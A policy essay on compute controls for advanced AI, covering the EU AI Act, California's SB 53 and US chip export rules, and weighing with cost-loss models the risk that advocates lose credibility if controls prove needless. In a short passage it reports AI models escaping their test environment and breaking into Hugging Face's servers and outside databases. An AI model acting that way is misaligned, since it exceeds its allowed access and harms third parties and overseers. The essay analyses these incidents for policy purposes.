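# The reputational cost to AI safety advocates if compute controls prove unnecessary

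## What compute controls are and why they are defended as insurance

Compute controls are rules that monitor or limit the computing power companies use to build advanced AI. People who fear catastrophic accidents or misuse have pressed governments to adopt them, and often defend them as insurance, a cost paid now against a disaster that may never come. This defence puts the advocates' credibility at risk. If they win a costly control and ten years pass without a catastrophe, the companies that paid for it will remember the expense, and the advocates' next warning may be dismissed even if it is right. Advocates, and the funders and officials who listen to them, therefore have reason to ask how large this risk is, and whether it should ever stop someone from asking for a control that otherwise seems worthwhile.

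### Why regulators reach for computing power

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI system. Training compute is usually measured as the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) gives 10^20 FLOPS as a typical figure for the capacity of a computing cluster in regulatory proposals. At full speed, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American laws.

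Regulators would rather act on what a model can do, but developers often discover a model's abilities only after they have trained or even released it, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Developers can estimate compute before training. Large training runs need huge, conspicuous data centres, and the chips come through a very narrow supply chain. Many of its steps have only one to three companies, whereas the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield thinks governments could concentrate on five to ten very large firms.

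All this makes compute a convenient proxy for danger, but it is only a proxy. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP by Belfield's figures, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2, and Belfield assumes that more compute will keep producing more capable models. Belfield writes that the paper's scenarios would be "much less motivating" if that stopped or if algorithms improved enough. Better algorithms do keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, so any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated.

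### From reporting duties to training caps

Compute governance is the regulation of AI through computing power. Its rules range from paperwork requirements to bans. A duty to report once training passes a compute threshold is among the least burdensome. The threshold is a number of operations above which a rule applies to a model or its developer.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and so carries systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Providers can contest the label by arguing that their model lacks such capabilities. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and the first formal requests for information followed on 24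 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fines at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

President Biden's 2023 executive order set 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for certain duties, but President Trump revoked it. A later Trump order sets up a voluntary scheme with no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers, according to the law firm Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

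State laws have kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models whose training, including later fine-tuning, exceeded it. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires every developer of such models to publish a transparency report with each new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Developers do not need permission before training. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with the same threshold. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper (2026), and Illinois's compulsory audits begin a year later. The state threshold covers far fewer models than the EU's. GPT-4 would be at twice the EU's threshold but a fifth of California's. Crowell counts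 only a handful of models above 10^26 today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Customer checks are somewhat more burdensome, because they require firms that rent out computing power to find out who is renting it and why. Banks call this "know your customer". The clearest American example came with a loosening of export controls. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that on 15 January 2026 the US moved from presuming it would refuse exports of certain advanced chips to China to reviewing each application. In return, the rule in the Federal Register requires the recipient to screen remote users and the applicant to list any based in, or with a parent company based in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

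That rule is already an example of the next kind of control, the export licence. The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese firms could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that supplies computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargo. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and scraps most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and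 its successor never enforced.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, describes it as a way to stop foreign companies from getting around existing restrictions on sensitive technology, which has little to do with AI accidents. The most forceful compute control now operating in the US is therefore justified by national security and rivalry with China. A decade without an AI catastrophe would not show whether it had been necessary on those grounds, but people might still blame safety advocates for it.

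Tracking built into the chips themselves would go further. Belfield sketches a sequence that starts with a unique identifier for each advanced chip and a registry of owners, then adds random audits and finally hardware features. In one scheme, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, which the auditor can detect without seeing the content of the computation. None of the rules described above requires any of this, and Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the hardware mechanisms in particular are not ready to deploy.

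The most expensive control is a cap on training, or a pause. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", which would combine hardware that enforces a tamper-proof ceiling on operations with a global registry of chips, quotas on chip production and export controls. Training above the ceiling would become technically infeasible as well as illegal. No government caps training compute.

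### Who asks for these controls

An AI safety advocate is anyone who presses governments or companies for precautions against severe harm from advanced AI. Some are academics, such as Belfield at Cambridge. Others are campaigners, such as a co-author of the Pause Button paper who belongs to PauseAI, a group that demands a pause in AI development. Some are newcomers working out where they could be useful. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) repeats an estimate that only 15 people work full time on AI safety legislation in California, which is few for the state that wrote the country's model law.

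Company staff belong on the list too, and people move between the companies, their regulators and outside expert groups. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53 (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), has thirteen authors. One has since joined the AI developer Anthropic, two have joined the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and one now works at the California office that receives incident reports under the law.

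These people want different things. Ziosi and colleagues favour making companies disclose what they know and giving public bodies the means to check it. Belfield would go further, in steps, and eventually require official approval before the largest training runs. Moses gives high priority to making companies accept outside evaluators, and wants binding safety standards and some form of emergency shutdown authority. California may be heading that way. On 18 November 2026 it released its next steps on mandatory standards, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). PauseAI wants it to be possible to stop training altogether. Only the mildest of these positions has much support outside the field. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency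 the right place to start, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law.

### The insurance argument

The case for acting early starts from uncertainty about the risks. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that advanced AI could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm, and that experts disagree about how likely this is. Aviation engineers can calculate risk from a long record of crashes and known faults, but Al Ramiah and colleagues observe that AI has no such record and that the ways it fails may be impossible to predict. Nobody knows how hard it will be to make very capable systems safe, and it could turn out to be fairly easy.

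Advocates also argue that governments should build controls before knowing whether they are needed, because building them takes time. Belfield expects the international institutions to take "years or decades", as the nuclear ones did. Even ordinary legislation is slow. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, the power to enforce them came a year later, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. A government that waits for proof that it needs a control may get it too late to build one. Al Ramiah and colleagues make this argument most forcefully, citing an estimate that leading developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028.

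The premium is what is given up for the precaution whether or not the harm would have come. For a reporting duty, that is mostly staff time, while for a cap it includes everything useful the forbidden models would have done, which could be a great deal. It therefore matters a lot whether an advocate is asking a government to build a control or to use it. A chip registry and a corps of trained inspectors would make a pause possible without starting one, and someone could consistently support building them while opposing a pause. The insurance argument supports building controls much more directly than using them.

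The comparison with household insurance fails in two ways. A fire policy pays out after a fire, so its value is obvious, whereas a compute control works only by preventing harm, which is harder to see. Householders also choose how much to spend on insurance, but advocates of compute controls ask the state to impose the expense on companies and their customers, many of whom think the risk is negligible.

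There is also a case for waiting. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too soon may entrench ineffective rules, and one that delays may leave people unprotected. Bommasani and colleagues stress that early design choices have lasting effects. They offer this as a reason to think about safety early, but it also means that a bad control would be hard to remove. SB 53 is an attempt to escape the dilemma by imposing a small burden in exchange for information. The information so far has been alarming. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases, risks that were hypothetical a few years ago. Those incidents make early action easier to defend, but they fall well short of the catastrophe that would vindicate a cap.

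### The worry about credibility

A warning has a quiet outcome if the period it covers ends without the predicted harm. It is a false alarm if the outcome is quiet and would have been quiet even without the precaution. People who have lived through false alarms, or what looked like false alarms, may respond less to the next warning, which is called the cry-wolf effect. The response rate is the chance that the people a warning addresses will act on it. The reputational cost is the harm that results when lost trust lowers the response rate for later warnings.

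Advocates have more to lose here than most people who issue warnings because they have only persuasion, while a regulator with legal powers can keep inspecting after the public stops believing in the danger. Their claim is also hard to check. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so an official who cannot follow the technical argument will rely on the advocate's record. If no disaster happens, people can easily see when the controls were imposed and whom they burdened, but not whether they prevented a disaster or were unnecessary.

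The insurance argument justifies the burden of compute controls by the enormous size of the harm they might prevent. By the same reasoning, losing trust does enormous expected harm if it makes governments even slightly less likely to heed a later, correct warning. Most advocates also expect AI systems to become more dangerous as they become more capable. If they are right, a control won early protects people while the danger is lower but uses up trust that advocates will need when it is higher.

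A needless compute cap may also damage the reputations of advocates who never asked for it. A minister who remembers the cap may forget that Belfield wanted risk assessments while PauseAI wanted a halt. President Trump has already dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax" (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). If a government had capped training because of the 2027–2028 estimate and 2029 then arrived without incident, such critics could cite that estimate against every advocate in the field, however unfairly, even without understanding the technology.

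## Stating in advance what would count as unnecessary

If no disaster has happened by 2029, a critic might call the cap unnecessary in any of five situations. AI may never have been dangerous in the way advocates feared. It may have been dangerous until engineers found a safer way to train it. The cap may have prevented the disaster, or it may have limited the wrong thing and had no effect. Or the disaster may still be coming. All of these are false alarms except the case where the cap prevented the disaster, but they give an official very different reasons to heed or ignore the next warning.

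### Five meanings of "unnecessary"

Advocates would fare worst if the danger was never real, but a decade without a disaster is not enough to show that. Suppose an advocate warned that models able to plan an attack on a power grid would lead to one. Ten years without an attack would be strong evidence against the warning if such models had been cheap and widely available for most of that time, with few safeguards, and had not produced even a near miss, but weak evidence if no model had ever become that capable. Strong evidence can therefore come only some years after models gain the capability. It is also strongest where controls are weakest, so a strict worldwide cap would stop anyone from collecting it.

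Compute controls may also prove unnecessary because something else removes a real danger, such as a training method that reliably keeps models from deceiving their operators. Researchers can test such a method fairly early by training similar models with and without it and comparing their behavior, though results from small models may not hold for large ones. If the method works, the advocate was right about the danger but mistaken that it called for controls. Even that is debatable, because a cap that delayed the most dangerous models by two years may have given researchers the time to find the method.

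If the control prevented the harm, the best evidence is a record of what it stopped. Inspectors might have halted a training run after the model failed a safety test, or officials might have refused chips to a buyer who turned out to be a front. Such records can appear within months. Deterrence leaves no such record, because a company has nothing to report if it never starts a dangerous run for fear of inspection.

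A control aimed at the wrong quantity fails because the danger comes from models it doesn't cover. Testing can detect this before a disaster, even in the first year. If a model below a compute threshold passes a test for the ability that legislators were worried about, the threshold has failed.

The hardest case to identify is a danger that is merely late. It looks just like a danger that was never real, and an advocate who keeps moving the date will sound like someone making excuses. Observers can tell the two apart by checking whether models have gained the abilities the warning depended on. It is reasonable to call the danger late if models are improving on the relevant tests but have not reached the stated level, and unreasonable if they passed that level years ago.

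*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that it may be difficult or impossible to know when that point is near, and therefore recommends acting conservatively. That may be good advice, but an advocate who relies on it alone has not said what would show the warning to be wrong.

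### The preparedness paradox and the year 2000 problem

The preparedness paradox is that a successful precaution removes the evidence that it was needed. If health officials contain an outbreak early, few people die, and the public may decide the disease was never much of a threat. The best-known example is the Y2K computer problem.

For decades, programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. People could demonstrate the fault well in advance. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills, which kept crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Companies and governments spent several years finding and repairing such code. Common estimates put the worldwide cost at $300 billion or more, and the US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion.

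Very little failed on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon could not process some spy-satellite images for several hours. Radiation-monitoring equipment broke down at a Japanese nuclear plant without endangering anyone. In one of the most serious known failures, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome before staff found the fault in May.

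Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less to repair Y2K bugs than the US or Britain, and they too had only minor problems. So did many small businesses and American schools that had not finished their repairs. The repairs therefore may not explain why so little went wrong. The Australian economist John Quiggin has argued from such comparisons that much of the spending was needless, and that many organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

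Engineers who did the work, such as Martyn Thomas in Britain, reply that they found and fixed faults that would have stopped important systems. They add that countries that prepared little, such as Italy, often depended less on old, custom-written software and bought many of their programs from American and European firms that had already fixed them. Late starters also had better tools, and lists of known faults that earlier teams had compiled.

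Both sides can be right about different systems. A bank could not reasonably wait for its interest calculations to go wrong across millions of accounts, but a school could wait and fix its timetable program in January 2000. The experience of the less prepared countries is good evidence that some of the $300 billion was wasted. Nobody can tell how much, because there is no comparison case in which nobody repaired anything, so both readings still have defenders 25 years later.

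It should have been easy to judge whether Y2K preparations were necessary. Everyone knew the date, engineers could test a system by setting its clock forward, and afterwards people could compare countries that had prepared to different degrees. Advocates of compute controls have no such date, and comparing countries would tell them less, since a dangerous model trained in one country could do harm in another, and a country without controls might benefit from safety methods developed by its regulated neighbours. If advocates wait until afterwards to explain that a control worked, they will be saying something anyone could say about any precaution.

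### When better algorithms outrun a compute threshold

Better algorithms can leave a compute threshold at the wrong level within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations now will need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

Barnett cites estimates of the rate that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and how long a threshold stays useful depends heavily on which estimate is right.

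| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | about 7 months |

Even the slowest of these rates is fast compared with legislation. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations when President Biden signed his order in October 2023 needed about a fiftieth as many when SB 53 took effect with the same threshold.

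Defenders of thresholds reasonably answer that leading developers also use more compute each year, so the newest and most dangerous models would stay above the threshold while older abilities slipped below it. Recent figures from Anthropic weaken this defence. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research.

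On these figures, most of the year's Claude models fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. The law counts fine-tuning, but this makes no difference if Anthropic's figure already includes the later stages of training, as the LessWrong user backslashN reports in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Anthropic still has duties under the law if any of its models exceeds the threshold. Even so, evidence that the threshold excluded leading models emerged without a catastrophe and within a year of the law taking effect.

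International caps would depend on the threshold much more than SB 53 does. backslashN called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public. It assumes that inspectors would already be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter inferred that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

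Vladimir Nesov replied in the same discussion that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, and that the strongest may have used more compute. Nesov supposes that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are three times as efficient. A developer would then still need 10^26 operations to match it. The objection is fair, because what matters is how much compute the dangerous abilities require, and Kaplan's figures do not establish that. But it leaves very little margin, because at the sixfold rate efficiency improves another threefold in about seven months.

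A cap might at least slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute for their experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this idea by estimating the compute used in the research that introduced each of 36 innovations in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Researchers limited to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 could still have developed about half. The estimates leave out failed experiments and the leading companies' secret work, so the true requirements may have been higher. But researchers who were short of compute would have learned to use less of it.

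In *The Closing Window*, Barnett combines a compute cap with restrictions on research that would undermine it, and expects that governments may have to lower the cap as algorithms improve. Both steps would make the controls more burdensome and advocates harder to trust. An advocate who had persuaded a government to adopt one cap would have to come back for a lower one, and then for limits on what scientists may study. Each request would sound like a new warning, made before events had confirmed the previous one.

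A fixed threshold can miss dangerous models, and if it is set low from the start, it can also burden harmless ones. A federal bill drafted by Anthropic would set the threshold at 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts leading models at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's figures suggest that his estimate is too high for most Claude models. Sacks still has a point about the future, because ordinary companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations as computing gets cheaper.

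Other measures also have faults. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity improves with better algorithms as well as with more compute, so a limit based on it would not go out of date as a compute limit would. A member of the evaluation group METR considers it "directionally much better than just compute", in a comment included in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Kaplan objects that developers could easily game perplexity and that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

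California's strictest AI rule may not use a numerical measure. In November 2026, the Governor of California released recommendations that include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a rule would depend on what the system does, so a model could not escape it through better algorithms, but inspectors would have to decide how much human input is enough.

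### Missing a real danger and guarding against nothing

When a control guards against a danger that doesn't exist, people learn to doubt the advocate's account of the danger, which every later warning depends on. If the danger is real but the control misses it, they doubt the advocate's judgement about remedies instead. An official might then be more willing to act on the next warning, but less willing to let the same people write the rule.

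A recent case in California followed this pattern. Two OpenAI models broke out of their testing environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, state officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. He did not take the officials' decision as a sign that he had worried too much. The incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act, though Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, warns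 that future ones may not be.

For the field as a whole, missing a real danger probably damages trust less than inventing one. For the people who designed the rule, missing a real danger could be worse. Companies would resent having paid for the rule, and anyone who was harmed would want to know why it had not protected them. The rule might also have made officials complacent. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that compute controls offer "misplaced reassurance" because they look strict while leaving other routes to dangerous AI open. They point to the Ukrainian military, which uses small models on hardware about fourteen times less powerful than one of Nvidia's H200 chips. That example is stronger evidence against export controls than against safety thresholds, since most safety advocates are worried about very capable general models. But misplaced reassurance would do harm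 in either case. If legislators rejected a better law because they thought the threshold had dealt with the problem, its designers would have done more harm than wasting money.

Advocates may not deserve all the blame, because they seldom get the rule they asked for. California Assembly staff listed the changes that narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' objections. One excluded models below the compute threshold, and another removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. The state's technology department can still recommend new definitions, but the legislature has to pass them. If the threshold fails, advocates who objected to these changes at the time can point to the record and defend themselves more easily than those who praised the final law without reservation.

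The threshold could also cover the wrong models without a disaster following, if the danger arrives later than expected. Companies would then complain that the rule was unnecessary, engineers would complain that it was ineffective, and both would have evidence.

### What an advocate could publish beforehand

Controls with vague aims are easy to attack and abandon. Gupta and Reddie argue that Washington never settled on a testable account of what its chip controls were supposed to prevent. When the Commerce Department announced in 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, it could cite the rule's burden on industry and its effect on relations with other countries without having to show that the danger had passed. Published criteria would have made the rule harder to drop for convenience and given critics a fair way to show that it had failed.

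An advocate asking for a threshold or a cap could publish a short statement along these lines, with different numbers if there are good reasons for them:

- The harm is one that SB 53 would call catastrophic, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.
- The clock starts when outside evaluators find a named ability in widely available models. If five years then pass without the harm or a serious near miss, and without controls that could explain the quiet, the advocate will say that the warning overstated the danger.
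- If a training method removes the dangerous behaviour from the largest models, and outside evaluators fail to defeat it for two years, the advocate will support repeal.
- The regulator should publish each training run that it refuses, changes or stops. If there are none in three years, the advocate will not claim that the control prevented a disaster.
- If a model below the threshold shows the named ability, the threshold has failed. The advocate will say so within six months and propose either a replacement or repeal.
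- If the ability has not appeared by the expected date, the advocate may set one new date, and must name the test results that justify it.

Supporters of compute controls give up the most by making the promise about the regulator's records. A control that worked purely by deterrence would leave no record, so the promise would bar them from taking credit for it, although they could not have proved that it worked anyway.

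Tying the clock to an ability lets people agree on what to do if the ability appears, even if they disagree about how fast AI is progressing. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, made this observation about commitments that take effect only when a model reaches a given capability. It also warned that such commitments depend on accurate tests, and that capability evaluations were not on track for the role people expected them to play. A poor test could start the clock too early or never start it. The statement should therefore name the test and who will run it, and explain what happens to the deadlines if the test proves unreliable.

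## Weighing a control with the loss of credibility included

An advocate who has published the conditions for admitting a mistake still has to decide whether to ask for the control. Weather forecasters have worked on a simpler version of this decision since the 1920s. People can use their cost-loss rule to decide whether a precaution is worth taking if they can estimate the probability of harm, the cost of the precaution and the loss it would prevent. The rule leaves out trust, but a term for it is easy to add.

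### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a council can grit its roads tonight at a cost of C. If it doesn't and ice forms, the accidents and delays will cost L. When the chance of ice is P, doing nothing costs P × L on average, while gritting always costs C. The council should therefore grit when P × L is greater than C or, equivalently, when P is greater than C/L. Richardson derives the rule this way in *Predictability and economic value* and traces the model back to the meteorologist Anders Ångström in 1922.

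Sensible people regularly pay to guard against things that probably won't happen. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth as much as the loss it would prevent, which people should take whenever the probability of the loss is above 10%. Real ratios of cost to loss are often lower. Richardson cites studies that put the ratio at 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.03 for drying raisins and between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchard growers.

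An honest forecaster with excellent judgement can lose an audience just by following this rule. Roulston and Smith (2004) apply it to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, and that a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each. C/L is then 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf even if he thinks there is only a one in ten chance of a wolf. As many as nine in ten of his alarms could be false even if his estimates were perfectly calibrated, but the villagers stopped listening after two or three false alarms.

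The gritting example assumes that gritting prevents the whole loss, but few compute controls would do that. Let e be the share of the loss that the control prevents. The control is worth adopting when P × e × L is greater than C.

Richardson warns that the rule suits people who care only about long-run average expense and can put a number on every consequence. A council's costs can average out over dozens of icy nights, but a government may adopt a training cap only once. Expected cost is still a reasonable guide to a single decision, but a government that especially wants to avoid the worst outcome may reasonably accept a higher cost than the rule allows.

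### Adding the loss of trust

Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulated a thousand years of floods in a community where false alarms reduce trust and people with less trust prepare less. Even when precautions cost nothing, forecasters did best by not warning of the less likely floods, because each false alarm increased the damage from later floods. In one run, repeated false alarms over ten years left people so distrustful that a severe flood twelve years later did more harm than it otherwise would have, even though forecasters had correctly warned of it.

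In the simulation, trust mattered most where high levees made floods rare, because people there had little recent experience of the danger. Advocates of compute controls depend on trust at least as heavily, for the same reason. But Sawada and colleagues concede that data do not fully support their assumptions about trust. The simulation is good evidence of what would happen if false alarms reduced trust, but it does not show that they do.

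The same cost can be written down for a compute control. The chance that the danger was never real is 1 − P. In that case the control will look like a false alarm, and the response rate will fall by some amount d. If officials used to act on 60% of warnings and now act on 40%, d is 0.2. Let Q be the chance that the next warning is right, and L′ the loss that officials would avert by heeding it. The expected cost of the lost trust is then (1 − P) × d × Q × L′, and the advocate should support the control when

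P × e × L > C + (1 − P) × d × Q × L′

In an illustrative case, with amounts in billions of dollars, the danger has a 5% chance of being real and would cost 1,000. The control costs 20 and would avert the whole loss, so its benefit is 0.05 × 1,000, or 50. The next warning has a 10% chance of being right, and heeding it would also avert a loss of 1,000. If the response rate falls by 0.2, the lost trust costs 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.10 × 1,000, or 19.

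| Share of loss averted (e) | Fall in response rate (d) | Benefit | Premium | Cost of lost trust | Total cost | Worth supporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 38 | 58 | No |
| 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 25 | 20 | 19 | 39 | No |

*All figures are illustrative.*

The fully effective control stops being worthwhile when d reaches about 0.32. The control that averts half the loss stops being worthwhile at about 0.05, so even a slight loss of trust makes it a mistake. Advocates therefore have little reason to risk their reputation on a control that barely justifies its premium. This should worry anyone who wants a fixed compute threshold, because e shrinks as algorithms improve.

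Lost trust also raises the probability of danger at which an advocate should speak up. Counting only the premium, the fully effective control is worth having if the danger is more than 2% likely. With d at 0.2, that threshold rises to about 3.9%. Roulston and Smith found a much larger effect in some of their cases. When a precaution cost a hundredth of the loss, the ordinary rule was to warn at a probability of 1%. If users were somewhat impatient with false alarms and confident forecasts were common, the best threshold was about 30%, and using it cut the average expected cost by more than half.

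But the gain fell below 5% when confident forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant. Such users act only when almost certain, and forecasters can rarely offer that certainty. Advocates of compute controls may well face an audience like this, in which case waiting for stronger evidence would gain them very little.

The least certain number is d. Roulston and Smith call the relation between false alarms and compliance "poorly understood", and later studies of hazard warnings differ on how large the effect is and whether it exists. The formula also slightly overstates the loss from reduced trust, because officials who ignore the next warning save the premium on the next control. If that premium is also 20, each warning they would have heeded was worth 80 to them on average instead of 100, and the answer changes when d is about 0.39.

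### What the formula leaves out

Suppose there is only a 30% chance that a government will agree to the control an advocate asks for. The expected benefit, after subtracting the premium, then drops from 30 to 9. If people remember the warning whether or not the government acted on it, the loss of trust is still 19, and the advocate would have done better to say nothing. If they remember only controls they had to pay for, the expected loss of trust shrinks in proportion, and the request is still worthwhile. I would guess that the actual loss is somewhere in between and depends on how publicly the advocate made the case. A highly public campaign for a cap that no legislature will pass is therefore worse than the basic formula suggests.

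Because of the preparedness paradox, trust can also fall when the danger was real and the control worked. The next warning is then more likely to be right, because the danger is still there. If it has a 50% chance of being right, the loss of trust adds 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 5, to the total cost in the second row of the table. That brings the total to 44, against a benefit of 50. With these numbers, the extra cost is always a tenth of the benefit, however likely the danger is. The paradox therefore seldom changes what advocates should ask for, though it may be very unfair to them.

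The formula adds up everyone's costs and benefits as if they all fell on one person. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, observes that the benefits of preparing for AI failures are spread thinly, while the costs fall on the few who must slow development, limit deployment or pay for standby capacity. A company might pay 15 of the 20 for a control and receive 1 of the 50 in benefits. It would have strong reason to oppose the control and, if nothing happened, to keep reminding officials of that. A higher premium therefore probably means a larger d, although the formula treats them as unrelated.

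Advocates bear almost none of the burden of a compute control, which makes it easy for them to ask for too much. But a damaged reputation harms them personally, which may make them too cautious. Their embarrassment or a lost invitation to advise a minister should count when weighing a control only if it makes officials less likely to heed a later warning.

In *What if the timelines are correct?*, Jack Clark (2025) of Anthropic separates "no regret" measures, such as building up independent testing of models, from measures that people would regret if powerful AI took longer to arrive. He puts compulsory pre-release testing in the second group because it would be very costly and could provoke a backlash. He adds that someone who gives dramatic public warnings about particular misuses that never happen looks like Chicken Little and has "desensitized people to future risks". Anthropic would have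 to pay for compulsory testing, which is a reason to check Clark's view of its cost, but his distinction between the two groups is sound. A measure that is useful even without a catastrophe has a benefit that the formula omits, and few people will later call it a false alarm.

A failed prediction may also do more harm to someone asking for a cap on AI training than to someone who says no cap is needed. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), students played a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. After misleading forecasts, they became less willing to follow advice to depart from their usual choice, but no less willing to follow advice to stick to it. For most governments, the usual choice is to leave AI training alone, so a call for a cap is advice to depart from it.

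### The reputational cost of silence

People can also lose trust in someone who failed to warn them. Before 1996, British ministers and civil servants played down the danger to people from BSE (mad cow disease). They wanted to prevent panic and protect beef exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to humans. The official BSE Inquiry (2000) found that the public felt betrayed, and that confidence in what the government said about risk was "a further casualty". It did not find that ministers had deliberately lied.

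Ministers were responsible for public safety and had offered reassurance, which is worse than silence. A campaigner who privately worries about a model and says nothing may never be found out. Silence probably does the most damage to the credibility of people whose job is to warn, such as government testers and the safety staff of AI companies, and more still if they have called a model safe.

The credibility lost by staying silent before a real disaster belongs on the other side of the inequality, as a reason to speak. Suppose that silence would lower the response rate to the next warning by 0.2, and that this warning would have a 50% chance of being right. Avoiding that loss is worth 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 5. The amount is small because the disaster is unlikely on these numbers, but it is enough to cancel the extra loss from an invisible success.

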